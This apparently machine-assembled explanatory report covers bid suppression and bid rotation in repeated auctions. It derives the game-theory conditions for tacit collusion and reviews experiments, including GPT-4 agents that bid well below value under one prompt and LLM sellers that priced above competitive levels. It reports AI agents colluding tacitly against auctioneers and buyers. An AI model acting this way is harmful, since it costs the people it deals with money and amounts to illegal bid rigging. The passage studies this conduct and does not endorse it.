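# Bid suppression and bid rotation by language-model agents in repeated auctions

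## What are bid suppression and bid rotation?

Bid suppression and bid rotation are two ways for bidders who meet repeatedly in auctions to keep money that would go to the auctioneer if they competed. In bid suppression, the bidders bid less than they would if they were competing. In bid rotation, they take turns winning. Firms that agree to do either are rigging bids, which is illegal and in many countries a crime. Economists have recently run auctions in which the bidders are language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that read and write text. Some of these models have bid far below what an item was worth to them, although nobody told them to collude. There have been few experiments, and several of the findings rest on a single study.

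### The auction and its mirror image

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder's value, v, is the most it could pay without losing money, so winning with a bid of b earns a profit of v − b, and losing earns nothing. The auctioneer's revenue is the winning bid, so lowering that bid by a dollar moves a dollar from the auctioneer to the winner.

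A bidder that bids its full value cannot profit even when it wins, so it has to bid less. Economists call this bid shading. A lower bid leaves more profit if it wins, but it is less likely to win.

In a procurement auction, the bidders are sellers competing for a buyer's contract, such as resurfacing a road. In the standard model, which *At What Cost?* (2026) sets out, each supplier knows its own cost and the range of costs its rivals might have. All suppliers bid at the same time, the lowest bidder is paid its bid, and the others receive nothing. The supplier's cost, c, replaces the bidder's value, and the winner's profit is b − c. Suppression in procurement means bids that stay too high.

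### Why a low bid proves nothing without a benchmark

A bidder who values an item at 1 and bids 0.50 could be colluding or bidding normally. To tell which, we compare the bid with the competitive benchmark, which is the set of bids that bidders would make in the equilibrium of a single auction, each acting alone. An equilibrium is a set of bidding rules, one for each bidder, such that no bidder can gain by changing only its own rule.

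Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at v = 1, and both know this. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, used this setting to study a simple trial-and-error algorithm, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used it to study language models. If both bidders bid 0.50, a coin toss picks the winner and each has an expected profit of 0.25. Either could instead bid 0.51, win for certain and earn 0.49. The same incentive exists at 0.51, 0.52 and so on, until outbidding the other no longer raises profit. The equilibrium bid is therefore v, or the last permitted bid below v if bids must come in fixed steps. A bid of 0.50 is about half the competitive bid.

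Now let each bidder's value be private, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose the rival always bids half its value. A bid of b beats the rival whenever the rival's value is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b, so the expected profit is 2b(v − b). That expression is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is the best reply to a rival who does the same, and *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016), a survey that works through this example, notes that it is the only equilibrium. With n bidders the same reasoning leads to maximizing bⁿ⁻¹(v − b), and the answer is

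b = (n − 1)v / n.

Bidders shade their bids less when they have more rivals. With three bidders, each bids two thirds of their value, and with ten, each bids nine tenths. The auctioneer's expected revenue with n bidders is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is only a third when there are two.

By this yardstick, when a bidder has a value of 1, a bid of 0.50 is collusive if its single rival is known to share that value, but competitive if the rival's value is private and uniformly distributed. We therefore can't tell much from the fact that an agent bid half its value unless we also know which auction it was in.

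The procurement formula needs no new derivation. *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion* (2021) uses a standard trick that converts a procurement auction into an ordinary one: treat 1 − c as the value and 1 − b as the bid. Putting these into the formula above gives

b = c + (1 − c) / n

for sellers whose costs are uniform between 0 and 1. With two sellers, one whose cost is 0.40 bids 0.70. That is a markup of 75 percent over cost with no collusion in it whatever. If both sellers had the same cost and knew it, competition would push their bids down to 0.40.

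These formulas assume that bidders care only about expected profit, but a bidder who dislikes risk would bid higher in a first-price auction to make losing less likely. They also assume that bids can take any value, while real bids come in cents or whole dollars. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Labs* that the standard equilibrium may not exist when values and bids are restricted to a grid, though, like most experimenters, they treat the formula as a good approximation when the steps are small. A gap of a few percent between a bid and its benchmark is therefore weak evidence of anything.

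### Suppression, rotation, cover bids and abstention

In this report, "bid suppression" means that everyone still bids, but they hold their bids below the competitive benchmark in an auction, or above it in procurement. Competition agencies use the phrase for firms that agree not to bid, or to withdraw a bid, so that a chosen rival wins. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2025) uses it this way in its guidelines on public procurement, as does the US Department of Justice in *Price Fixing, Bid Rigging, and Market Allocation Schemes*, a primer for buyers. Here, that conduct is called abstention.

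Bid rotation is a pattern in which bidders take turns winning. The turns need not be equal or strictly alternate. Firms may divide contracts so that each gets about the same amount of money, as the OECD describes, or a share that fits its size. Such a rotation is much harder to see in a list of winners than a simple A, B, A, B sequence.

Under bid rotation, a bidder that is not due to win can abstain or submit a cover bid, which is meant to lose but makes the auction look contested. A cover bid in procurement is too high or comes with terms the buyer will not accept, while in a first-price auction it is too low. The US Department of Justice calls cover bidding the most frequent form of bid rigging.

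Bid rotation concerns who wins and bid suppression concerns the price, and either can occur without the other. Two bidders could take turns winning while the winner paid full value every time, and the auctioneer would lose nothing. They could also suppress their bids and leave the winner to chance.

### Tacit and explicit collusion

Collusion is explicit when bidders coordinate through messages or an agreement, and tacit when they do better than the competitive benchmark without either. Low bids can last without an agreement if each bidder expects to lose more in later auctions than it would gain by bidding higher today.

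An agreement between competitors is what makes these practices illegal. According to the US Department of Justice, prosecutors need not show that the agreement was written or express, and they can build a case on circumstantial evidence such as suspicious bid patterns. But a pattern by itself is only a reason to investigate. A firm too busy to take on a job may lawfully submit a bid it expects to lose so that it stays on the buyer's list, but the same bid is illegal if the firm agreed with a competitor to submit it.

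Economists who study algorithms judge collusion by outcomes. Banchio and Skrzypacz describe bids below value as "tacit-collusive" even though the algorithms that produced them kept almost no record of past auctions. Fish and colleagues adopt a broad definition from earlier work, under which algorithmic collusion is any result that learning algorithms produce without human design and that is better for the firms than the competitive one. This definition is practical because nobody has to establish what a program intended, but it is rather permissive, since it would include two bidders that have only failed to learn how to compete.

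### How a language model bids

A language model retains nothing between calls, so researchers who want to use one as a bidder have to decide what text to give it before each auction and what to do with the text it produces. Fish and colleagues built their bidding agent on an early version of GPT-4, and it follows the same steps each time.

1. A program assembles the prompt, the text that the model will receive. The prompt opens with the goal, which is to maximize the user's profit "in the long run". It encourages the model to explore many strategies, including risky ones, and adds a hint. In one version of the prompt the hint is that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits; in the other, that higher bids are more likely to win.
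2. The prompt gives the agent's value for the item.
3. Next come two short files, one of plans and one of insights, which the model wrote at the previous auction.
4. A table covers up to 100 past auctions. It lists the agent's own bid, whether it won, and its profit. After a loss it also shows the winning bid; after a win, the payment and the bid that would have been enough.
5. The model fills in a template with its observations, new plans, new insights and a bid. The program enters the number as the bid and saves the notes for next time, overwriting the old ones.

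The other bidder is a separate agent with its own files. Neither agent receives the other's notes, so they share only the record of bids.

The model has little information to base its bids on early in a run. Before the third auction of one run, in which the item was worth 1.00 to the agent, it had only two past results and a few sentences of notes carried forward. It had won the first auction with a bid of 0.90, and the table showed that 0.30 would have been enough. In its notes, the agent interpreted this as a sign of weak competition and proposed a much lower bid. It then bid 0.40 in the second auction and lost to a bid of 0.50.

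The prompt contains no instruction to collude, but it also gives no information about the rival's value or the number of rivals. The benchmark of v applies to bidders who know that they share a value. These agents would have to infer that from the bids, and until it does, an agent might bid low for reasons unrelated to its rival's cooperation.

Fish and colleagues tested the effect of the notes in a simpler task, in which a single seller had to find its most profitable price. The agent found it in 12 of 12 runs with its notes intact, and in 6 of 12 when both files were erased after every period. The test involved no rival and no auction, so it is evidence that notes help an agent learn from experience, but not that they help two agents keep bids low.

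Shah and colleagues typically use three bidders and run 15 auctions in each experiment. In each auction, the model proposes a bidding plan, receives a new private value, and bids. It then sees its own result and all the bids, and writes a reflection that is added to the history for the next auction. Because values are private in this design, competitive bidders are expected to bid well below their values, by a third if there are three bidders and values are uniformly distributed.

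### Ten auctions, three ways

In this invented example, bidders A and B each value an item at $100, and both know it. The auctioneer sells one such item in each of ten auctions, accepts only whole-dollar bids, and breaks ties with a coin toss.

| | Bids in each auction | Winners, auctions 1 to 10 | Revenue | Profit of each bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Both bid $99 | B A A B A B B B A A | $990 | $5 |
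| Suppression | Both bid $60 | A A B A B B A B B A | $600 | $200 |
| Rotation | Winner bids $60, loser bids $45 | A B A B A B A B A B | $600 | $200 |

Under competition, the auctioneer collects 10 × $99 = $990, and the bidders earn $1 on each win. Under suppression, the auctioneer collects 10 × $60 = $600. The $390 difference goes to the bidders, who now earn $40 on each win. Under rotation, the $45 bids are cover bids, and the revenue is again $600.

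An auctioneer could not tell suppression from rotation by revenue alone, but could by looking at the list of winners, because coin tosses would produce ten strictly alternating winners only once in 512 tries. Rotation also loses no value when the bidders share a valuation, since the item is worth $100 to whoever gets it. If values were private and the bidders alternated regardless, about half the time the item would go to the bidder who valued it less, leaving less profit to share.

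In procurement, where the bidders are sellers, collusion raises the price instead of lowering it. If two sellers each had a cost of $100 per contract and bid $140 when competition would have brought their bids down to $101, the buyer would pay $1,400 for ten contracts instead of $1,010.

How to judge the $60 bids still depends on the benchmark. If the two bidders had held private values drawn uniformly between $0 and $100, neither would have bid more than $50 in equilibrium, and ten auctions would have raised about $333 on average. Revenue of $600 would then have indicated unusually competitive bidding.

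## Why can bidders in repeated auctions keep bids low without an agreement?

In the earlier example, two bidders each bid $60 for an item worth $100, and either could have won for certain by bidding $61. But a bidder who does this may face a rival who bids $99 in every later auction, which leaves almost no profit. Whether this threat keeps bids low depends on how much the bidders care about later auctions, and some short algebra shows how much is enough.

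The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a bidder values a dollar of profit in the next auction relative to a dollar in this one. If d is 0.9, a dollar in the next auction is worth 90 cents today and a dollar in the one after is worth 81 cents. A dollar in every auction from now on is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). The discount factor can also include the risk that the auctions stop. A bidder who doesn't mind waiting, but thinks each auction has a 20 percent chance of being the last, has a d of 0.8.

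### Splitting the wins by coin toss

Suppose two bidders share a known value v, and each bids a low amount b until somebody bids more than b, then bids competitively forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat to bid competitively is credible because competitive bidding is an equilibrium of the single auction, so once it starts, neither bidder gains by abandoning it alone.

While the rule holds, each bidder wins half the time and expects (v − b)/2 per auction. A bidder who cheats by going slightly above b earns about v − b once and nothing afterwards. Cheating does not pay if

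(v − b) / (2(1 − d)) ≥ v − b,

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2.

If two bidders each value the item at v = 10 and the low bid is b = 2, each expects to earn 4 per auction by cooperating, while a bidder who cheats earns 8 once and nothing afterward. With a discount factor of d = 0.5, the stream of 4s is worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, so the bidder is indifferent between cooperating and cheating. Cooperation holds at d = 0.6, where the stream is worth 10, and fails at d = 0.4, where it is worth 6.67.

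The bid b drops out of the condition, so suppressing bids to 2 takes no more patience than suppressing them to 9. A lower b makes cheating more profitable, but it also increases, in the same proportion, the profit a bidder loses when the other stops cooperating. The condition therefore doesn't help two bidders who cannot talk settle on the same b. In procurement, the size of the markup drops out in the same way.

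### Taking turns

In a rotation, the bidder to worry about is the one whose turn it is not. It earns nothing today, v − b in the next auction, and v − b in every second auction after that, which is worth d(v − b)/(1 − d²) in total. If it cheats, it earns about v − b now and nothing later. Waiting is worthwhile if

d + d² ≥ 1,

so d must be at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

With a value of v = 10, a low bid of b = 2 and a discount factor of d = 0.6, waiting for the next turn is worth 0.6 × 8 / 0.64 = 7.50, less than the 8 from cheating, so rotation fails. Tying at the low bid would still hold at the same discount factor. Each bidder's profit averages 4 per auction under both schemes, but under rotation the bidder whose turn it is to lose earns nothing from an auction it could win for a profit of 8. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that cheating on a rotation raises the chance of winning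 from 0 to 1, while cheating on a tie raises it only from 1/2 to 1.

The designated winner has little reason to bid much more than the cover bid. In the invented example of ten auctions, the winner bid $60 against a cover bid of $45, but could have won with $46 without harming its partner. The cover bid therefore tends to set the price. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's version, the loser bids the lowest amount allowed and the winner bids one step more.

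The payment rule strongly affects how easily bidders can sustain rotation. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The designated winner can therefore bid almost v and still pay only the cover bid, while a partner who outbid it would have to pay almost v. Banchio and Skrzypacz show that the patience needed for rotation in this format falls towards zero as the bid steps become finer.

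### More bidders need more patience

If n bidders tie at b, each expects (v − b)/n per auction, and the condition becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n. In a rotation of n bidders, a bidder has the strongest incentive to break the rotation in the auction just after it has won, when its next turn is n − 1 auctions away, and the condition is then dⁿ⁻¹ + dⁿ ≥ 1.

| Bidders | Lowest d for ties | Lowest d for rotation |
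|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.930 |

None of these numbers is high for a business. A firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year and bids once a month has a d of about 0.992, if the auctions are sure to continue. Impatience alone would rarely stop even ten such firms from keeping bids low. Their harder problems are finding a common scheme and noticing when somebody breaks it.

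### The same conditions when bids come in steps

In an appendix, Banchio and Skrzypacz derive both two-bidder conditions for a value of 1 and a grid of m evenly spaced bids, the highest of them one step below the value. For ties they get

d ≥ (m − 2) / (2m − 3),

and for rotation

d ≥ ½√((10m − 11)/(2m − 3)) − ½.

Their simulations use steps of 0.05, so m = 19 and the thresholds are 0.486 and 0.631. As the steps shrink, the thresholds converge to the 0.5 and 0.618 derived above.

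The small differences come from the grid. Because the highest bid is below the value, competition still leaves each bidder half a step of profit per auction. This makes the punishment a little milder, so both schemes require more patient bidders. Under ties, a cheat must also pay a full step more than its rival, which more than offsets the milder punishment. In a rotation, a cheat can avoid paying the extra step. If bidders learn only who won, the waiting bidder can match the designated winner's bid and hope to win the coin toss, and the others can't detect the attempt if it loses.

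### What the bidders need to see

Two bidders who tie at the same low bid need to see what was bid. A bidder who learns only that it lost cannot tell whether it lost the tie by chance or its rival bid more, since it expects to lose half the time anyway. Even if the rival kept to the low bid, the bidder would lose all of the next five auctions one time in 32. It could punish its rival after a long losing streak, but it would sometimes punish a rival that had kept to the low bid and destroy the profit of both. Banchio and Skrzypacz assume for this scheme that both bids become public. Publishing only the winning bid would be enough, because a bidder who breaks the scheme by bidding higher wins the auction.

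Rotation works with less information, because a bidder that wins out of turn reveals its cheating. With two bidders, each can work out who won from its own result, so rotation is possible even if the auctioneer publishes nothing. With three, a bidder that loses when it was its turn to win cannot tell which of the other two won unless someone announces the winner.

Publishing bids can make it easier for bidders to enforce bid suppression. The agents built by Fish and colleagues saw the winning bid after each loss, so they had the information to enforce either suppression or rotation, but this does not show that they used it that way.

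### Why ties make rotation unnecessary

When the bidders share a known value, they can all make the same low bid and let the auctioneer break the tie with a coin toss. This divides the wins equally on average, at the same low price as a rotation would, and no bidder has to sit out. Leyton-Brown, Tennenholtz and colleagues, in *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants*, describe the same method in McAfee and McMillan's theory of cartels whose members cannot pay one another. The members all bid the reserve price, the lowest bid the auctioneer accepts, and the auctioneer's tie-breaking rule picks the winner.

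Bidders also need a way to start rotating without communicating. Banchio and Skrzypacz concede that two silent bidders are unlikely to settle on one taking the odd auctions and the other the even ones. They suggest it is more plausible that both bid the same in the first auction, and the winner of each auction then lets the other win the next. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* (2008) proves that collusion is impossible if bidders' strategies never refer to other bidders by name. Even with names, the lack of communication limits what impatient bidders can earn, though sufficiently patient ones can earn close to what they would if they could talk.

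So rotation between bidders with equal values would be slightly odd when they can tie instead. It makes more sense if the auctioneer hides the bids or breaks ties in favor of one bidder.

### A known last auction

If both bidders know that the tenth auction is the last, they bid competitively in it whatever happened before, because they have no later profit to protect. Cheating in the ninth auction therefore cannot reduce their profit in the tenth, so they bid competitively in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier auction, back to the first, and it rules out rotation as well as tied low bids.

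The unraveling depends on the single auction having only one equilibrium. If there are two, bidders can play the more profitable one in the last auction as a reward for keeping earlier bids low. Coarse bid steps can create a second equilibrium. With a value of $100 and whole-dollar bids, both bidding $99 is an equilibrium, but so is both bidding $98, because a bidder who moved up to $99 would only exchange an even chance of $2 for a certain $1. Expected profit differs by only 50 cents per bidder, but this is enough to support progressively lower bids in earlier auctions. If bidders do not discount future profits and both bid $98 in the tenth and last auction, they can just sustain bids of $97 in the ninth, $95 in the eighth and $91 in the seventh. The unraveling is complete only when bids can move in very fine steps.

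Bidders can also keep bids low when they don't know which auction will be the last. If there is always some chance of another auction, that chance is included in d, and the earlier conditions apply.

### When values are private

Suppose two bidders each draw a new private value between 0 and 1 before every auction, with all numbers equally likely. If they compete, each earns an average profit of 1/6 per auction. If they take turns winning at a price near zero, each wins half the auctions with an average value of 1/2, for an average profit of 1/4 per auction. They would earn the most, 1/3 each, if the bidder with the higher value always won at a price near zero.

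Ties at a price near zero also give each bidder an expected profit of 1/4 per auction, because the coin toss picks the winner regardless of who values the item more. Sustaining these ties now requires much more patience. A bidder who draws a value of 1 gains 1/2 by cheating. Punishment lowers its expected profit by only 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 in each later auction, because it still earns 1/6 when the bidders compete. The condition is therefore d/(12(1 − d)) ≥ 1/2, or d ≥ 6/7, about 0.857. For rotation, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.914.

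The bidders would like to give each item to whoever values it more, but if they asked each other, both would claim a high value. *Bidding Rings in Repeated Auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 1999) starts from McAfee and McMillan's result that bidders with private information who cannot pay one another can do no better than rotation, however well they enforce their rules. The result applies to schemes that ignore earlier auctions.

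*Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 2004) showed that bidders can earn more than they would by taking turns in a fixed order, without communicating and even if they see only who won each auction. Bidders can do this by letting past wins determine who may win next. Suppose the winner of today's auction must sit out the next one, which its rival then wins at a price near zero. A patient bidder who loses today can expect to gain about 1/2 tomorrow. With a value of 0.3 for today's item, it would rather lose and wait, but with a value of 0.9 it would rather win and give up its next turn. Because bidders give up a future win only when they value the current item enough, the item goes to the higher-value bidder more often than under a fixed order.

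The gain from this is easier to see in a related scheme with explicit communication. In Aoyagi's *Bid rotation and collusion in repeated auctions* (2003), two bidders report their values to a go-between, who lets the one with the higher report win at the reserve price. The winner then risks a run of auctions that favor its rival, and this risk rises with the value it reported, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. For uniformly distributed values and a reserve price of zero, Aoyagi calculates that bidders earn 50 percent of the best possible profit under competition, 75 percent under rotation and 88.6 percent under this scheme, with a discount factor of at least 0.95. A simpler scheme in Vergote's *Collusion in repeated auctions*, also with communication, closes a third of the gap between rotation and the best possible outcome as bidders become very patient.

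Aoyagi also shows that bidders can do without the go-between's reports. They can keep their bids very close to the reserve price, bidding slightly more within that narrow range when their value is higher. If the auctioneer announces the winner and the winning bid, the last few cents of that bid reveal the winner's value, which the bidders can use to decide whom to favor next. This version needs a public random signal, such as a coin flip that everyone can see. *Endogenous bid rotation in repeated auctions* (2013) presents a two-bidder scheme that does better than rotation and needs neither communication nor such a signal.

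Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn also prove that bidders who don't communicate cannot capture the whole surplus, though the loss shrinks as their number grows, and a large cartel can come close. One plausible reason is that less surplus is lost when a bidder sits out of a large group. With two bidders, removing one lowers the expected highest value from 0.67 to 0.50, while with ten it falls only from 0.91 to 0.90. The result concerns how much very patient bidders can earn, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that larger groups need more patience.

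Under schemes of this kind, a bidder who had won recently would be less likely to win again, but the bidders would not win in a fixed order.

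## Do language-model bidders lower their bids in repeated first-price auctions?

Two bidders with the same known value for an item can keep their bids low if each cares about profit in the next auction at least half as much as profit in the current one. Only one published experiment appears to have tested directly whether language models do this in first-price auctions. Fish and colleagues ran pairs of GPT-4 agents through 300 consecutive auctions. The agents often bid well below their value under one prompt and close to their full value under another, although both prompts asked them to maximize long-run profit and differed by only one reminder.

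### The auction and its feedback

Fish and colleagues used the same auction as Banchio and Skrzypacz, who had found that Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, bid low in it. Both agents have the same value, v, throughout a run. Fish and colleagues set v at $1, $3.20 or $10, because a language model might react to the size of the numbers. In March 2024, they did four runs for each combination of value and prompt, for a total of 24 runs and 7,200 auctions.

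Every agent used the 0613 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the model's output is, and at this setting two agents with the same prompt and history could bid differently. The prompt did not include the number of auctions remaining, so the agents could not reason backward from a known last auction.

With only two bidders, the feedback showed each agent the other's bid every time, whether it won or lost, so neither could raise its bid without revealing it to the other. With three bidders, the same feedback would reveal less, since a loser would see only the winner's bid and the winner only the runner-up's. The rule is realistic, since Google began giving bidders feedback on the bid needed to win when it switched its advertising auctions to the first-price format.

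This is about the best information bidders could have for enforcing low bids. It also shows a winner how much it overpaid, which led the agent in the earlier example to cut its bid from 0.90 to 0.40. Two agents that both react this way can bring bids down, at least for a while, without either expecting the other to cooperate.

### Two prompts that differ in one reminder

Prompts A1 and A2 differ only in the two hints described earlier. A1 contains the reminder that lower bids mean higher profits, and A2 the reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Neither prompt mentions cooperation or retaliation. In a 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues stressed that both reminders are true under either prompt.

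Under A1, the agents earned an average profit of 0.115v each. Under A2, they bid approximately their full value and earned 0.006v each.

There was no third group without a reminder, so we know that the two prompts led to different bids, but not how these agents would have bid with neither reminder. A1 may have lowered bids that would otherwise have been close to v, or A2 may have raised bids that would otherwise have been low.

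Both bidders in a run also had the same prompt. In their pricing experiments, Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, and the agent with the more competitive prompt earned more than its rival. The difference could be even larger in an auction, where a bidder offering three quarters of its value would win almost nothing against one offering nearly all of it, unless it raised its bids. Competing firms would normally write their own prompts, so the lack of runs with different prompts matters to anyone applying the result outside the laboratory.

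### What the auctioneer lost

Fish and colleagues report the bidders' profits, which determine the auctioneer's average revenue. The item always sells and is worth v to whoever wins, so the winning bid and the two bidders' profits add up to v. Under A1, each bidder's profit averaged 0.115v, so revenue averaged v − 2 × 0.115v = 0.77v. In the table, the profits per bidder under A1 and A2 are the published figures, and the rest are calculated.

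| | Profit per bidder | Both bidders' profit | Auctioneer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A1 | 0.115v | 0.230v | 0.770v |
| Prompt A2 | 0.006v | 0.012v | 0.988v |
| Both bid v | 0 | 0 | v |

For an item worth $10, the auctioneer collected about $7.70 per auction from A1 agents, 22 percent less than the $9.88 it collected from A2 agents. The $7.70 is the average of the higher bid in each auction, so the average of all A1 bids was at most $7.70 and probably lower.

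The A2 agents' small profit is close to what competition would produce when bids are in whole cents. If both agents bid one cent below v, each earns an average of half a cent per auction, which is 0.5 percent of a $1 item, 0.05 percent of a $10 item, and about 0.2 percent on average over the three values. Both bidding two cents below v is also an equilibrium, and it raises that average to about 0.5 percent, slightly less than the A2 agents' 0.6 percent. The A1 agents' 11.5 percent is far too large to be explained by the size of the bid steps.

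Suppression under A1 was still incomplete. The agents kept 23 percent of v, but they could have shared almost all of it if both had bid close to zero. In the main pricing experiment, by contrast, agents whose prompt repeated the goal of long-run profit earned close to what a monopolist would.

Suppose both A1 agents bid $7.70 for a $10 item. Each earns $1.15 on average, but either could bid $7.71, win for certain and earn $2.29, so these bids are not an equilibrium of a single auction. They could last in repeated auctions if each agent expected a higher bid to set off competition later, or if neither agent had worked out that bidding one more cent would nearly double its expected profit.

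Multiplying these averages by 300 may not give the total loss over a run. In the pricing experiments, Fish and colleagues averaged profits over only the last 50 of the 300 periods. If they did the same for the auctions, the averages leave out the earlier auctions, where revenue could have been quite different.

### The statistical tests

Fish and colleagues compared average profits under the prompts using a two-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. They found p < 0.01, so a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments if the prompts made no difference. They used only one bidder from each run because two bidders who react to each other are not independent observations. This is correct, but it leaves only 12 observations per prompt.

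They also found that A1 agents bid below v on average (one-sample t-test, again p < 0.01). However, an agent that was learning to compete but still tried a low bid now and then could produce the same result. Winning with a bid above v loses money, so a sensible bidder's mistakes and experiments, which the prompt asked for, will nearly all fall below v and pull its average down.

For that reason, the comparison with A2 is better evidence. Agents with the A2 prompt had the same encouragement to explore, the same feedback and the same number of auctions, and they bid about v. Exploration alone therefore doesn't explain the A1 bids, unless the reminder changed how the agents explored.

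### Tests for prices that have no counterpart for bids

Fish and colleagues report the auctions in one appendix of a study about pricing. They tried to find out why prices stayed high in the pricing part, but did not repeat that work for the auctions.

They first checked that GPT-4 could maximize profit as the only seller. It earned 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of periods after the first 100. The equivalent check for auctions would be to put an agent against a rival that always bids, say, 0.50, and see whether the agent learns to bid 0.51. Without such a check, we don't know whether an A1 agent that kept bidding low could find the more profitable bid.

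Fish and colleagues also measured how each seller responded to the other. According to the regression in their talk, under the prompt that produced the highest prices, a seller cut its price by about 10 cents in the period after its rival cut by $1. Under the other prompt, the response was about 2 cents. There is no such estimate for bids. A more direct test of punishment would be to rewind a run to a point where both agents were bidding low, make one of them bid high once, and check whether the other raised its bids and for how long. Nobody has published that test for these auctions.

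The pricing agents' written plans provided a third kind of evidence. Fish and colleagues rewound the pricing runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set higher prices. The bidding agents also wrote plans, but the appendix contains no analysis of them. It also doesn't list who won each auction, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the agents took turns winning.

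In their talk, Fish and colleagues said that A1 "colludes". That is fair under their broad definition, which is based only on outcomes. Under a narrower definition, bidders collude only if they keep their bids low because they expect punishment otherwise. A1's low bids don't establish this, since the prompt's wording or caution could also explain them.

### One model and two bidders

GPT-4-0613 was an old model when Fish and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026. That February, they had rerun the pricing experiment, but not the auctions, with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. In 21 runs with the prompt that had produced the highest prices, the average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

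Pricing experiments give some reason to expect that another model would bid differently. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), sellers built on Anthropic's Claude earned substantially more than the competitive profit in all 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 for Google's Gemini, 10 of 20 for DeepSeek and 6 of 20 for GPT. The GPT sellers' prices never settled and averaged more than a monopolist would charge, so their low count was not a result of harder competition. An auction experiment that used only one of these models could easily be misleading about the others.

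The number of bidders probably matters too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers settled on prices 22 percent above the competitive level in all 10 runs. With five sellers, prices had not settled after 1,000 periods, and the lowest price was about 3 percent above the competitive level. The two percentages are measured slightly differently, but the drop is consistent with the theory that larger groups need more patience to sustain collusion. Fish and colleagues tested only pairs of bidders, where coordination should be easiest.

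### Later first-price experiments

No published experiment appears to have rerun the Fish auction with a newer model or a third bidder. The closest later study, *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses private values. It tested five models in single auctions, usually with three bidders whose values were drawn uniformly from 0 to 49. In a repeated version with GPT-4o, the agents saw the results of earlier auctions. The study found no meaningful learning over 15 rounds, and bids did not drift downwards.

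The single auctions provide a baseline for that result. With three bidders, the competitive benchmark is two thirds of a bidder's value. Shah and colleagues found that, among bids more than 2 percent away from this benchmark, 86 percent of GPT-4o's were too high, as were 98 percent of Claude 3.5 Haiku's and 90 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, always bid within 2 percent of the benchmark. Only the small Llama-3-8B usually bid too low.

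So most of these models bid at or above the competitive level, which benefits the auctioneer. Low bids alone don't show collusion, however. The low Llama bids came from single auctions, with no later profit to protect, so they were poor bids rather than the kind of tacit collusion that repetition makes possible.

This is weak evidence against the A1 result, because suppression was much harder in the repeated version. It lasted a twentieth as long, and with private values, bidders must be more patient to keep bids low. If three bidders tie at a price near zero, each earns an average of 1/6 per auction when values run from 0 to 1, against 1/12 under competition. A bidder with a value of 1 gains 2/3 by slightly outbidding the others and loses 1/12 in each later auction, so low bids last only if the discount factor is at least 8/9. In the auction that Fish and colleagues used, 1/2 is enough.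 The same agents could reasonably bid low in that auction and compete in this one.

Whether a bid counts as suppression also depends on the setting. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o bid 0.82 to 0.88 of its value under three different payment rules, only one of which rewards bidding below value. Such bids are above the benchmark against two rivals with private values, but they would count as suppression against one rival with the same known value.

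*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) also uses repeated sealed bids, from merchants competing for customers. It follows a single language model, so it cannot show whether two of them would jointly bid less competitively.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on a different way for the auctioneer to lose money. The researchers combined each of 20 models with three prompts to make 60 agents, which bid in 200 first-price rounds at each of five temperatures. They measured whether two agents built on the same model tended to bid high or low in the same rounds, beyond what the features of the item for sale would explain. They did not test whether bids were below the competitive benchmark.

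Such a correlation can cost the auctioneer money even if no bidder lowers its average bid. The higher of two bids, each uniform between 0 and 1, averages 2/3 if the bids are independent but only 1/2 if they are always identical. At a temperature of 0.3, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.030 to 0.078, and almost exactly zero between agents on different models. The average effect is real but small, and they do not treat it as an estimate of lost revenue.

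Correlation between bidders running on the same model could not account for the 22 percent difference in the auctioneer's revenue in the Fish auctions. Both bidders in each auction ran on the same model, but at a temperature of 1, where Xu and colleagues' strictest estimate of the correlation was −0.008, with an interval that includes zero.

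## Do language-model sellers push prices up when they compete for contracts or payouts?

Language-model sellers have charged more than the competitive benchmark in some simulated markets, but few of those markets work like a procurement auction, or tender. The closest is an auction in which bidders wait until a platform offers them enough money.

### Waiting for a better payout

Tolety (2025), in *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, studied language models that decide when to accept a payout from a platform in repeated Dutch auctions. In the familiar Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. When the bidders are paid for doing a job, the natural counterpart is a payout that starts low and rises:

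1. The platform posts a payout for the job.
2. Each bidder accepts it or waits.
3. If nobody accepts, the platform raises the payout.
4. The first bidder to accept gets the job and that payout. The others get nothing, and the next auction begins.

A bidder in this auction decides only the lowest payout it will accept. Until the auction ends, it learns only that no rival has accepted yet. It therefore faces the same problem as a seller submitting a sealed bid, and in theory the two formats should produce the same prices.

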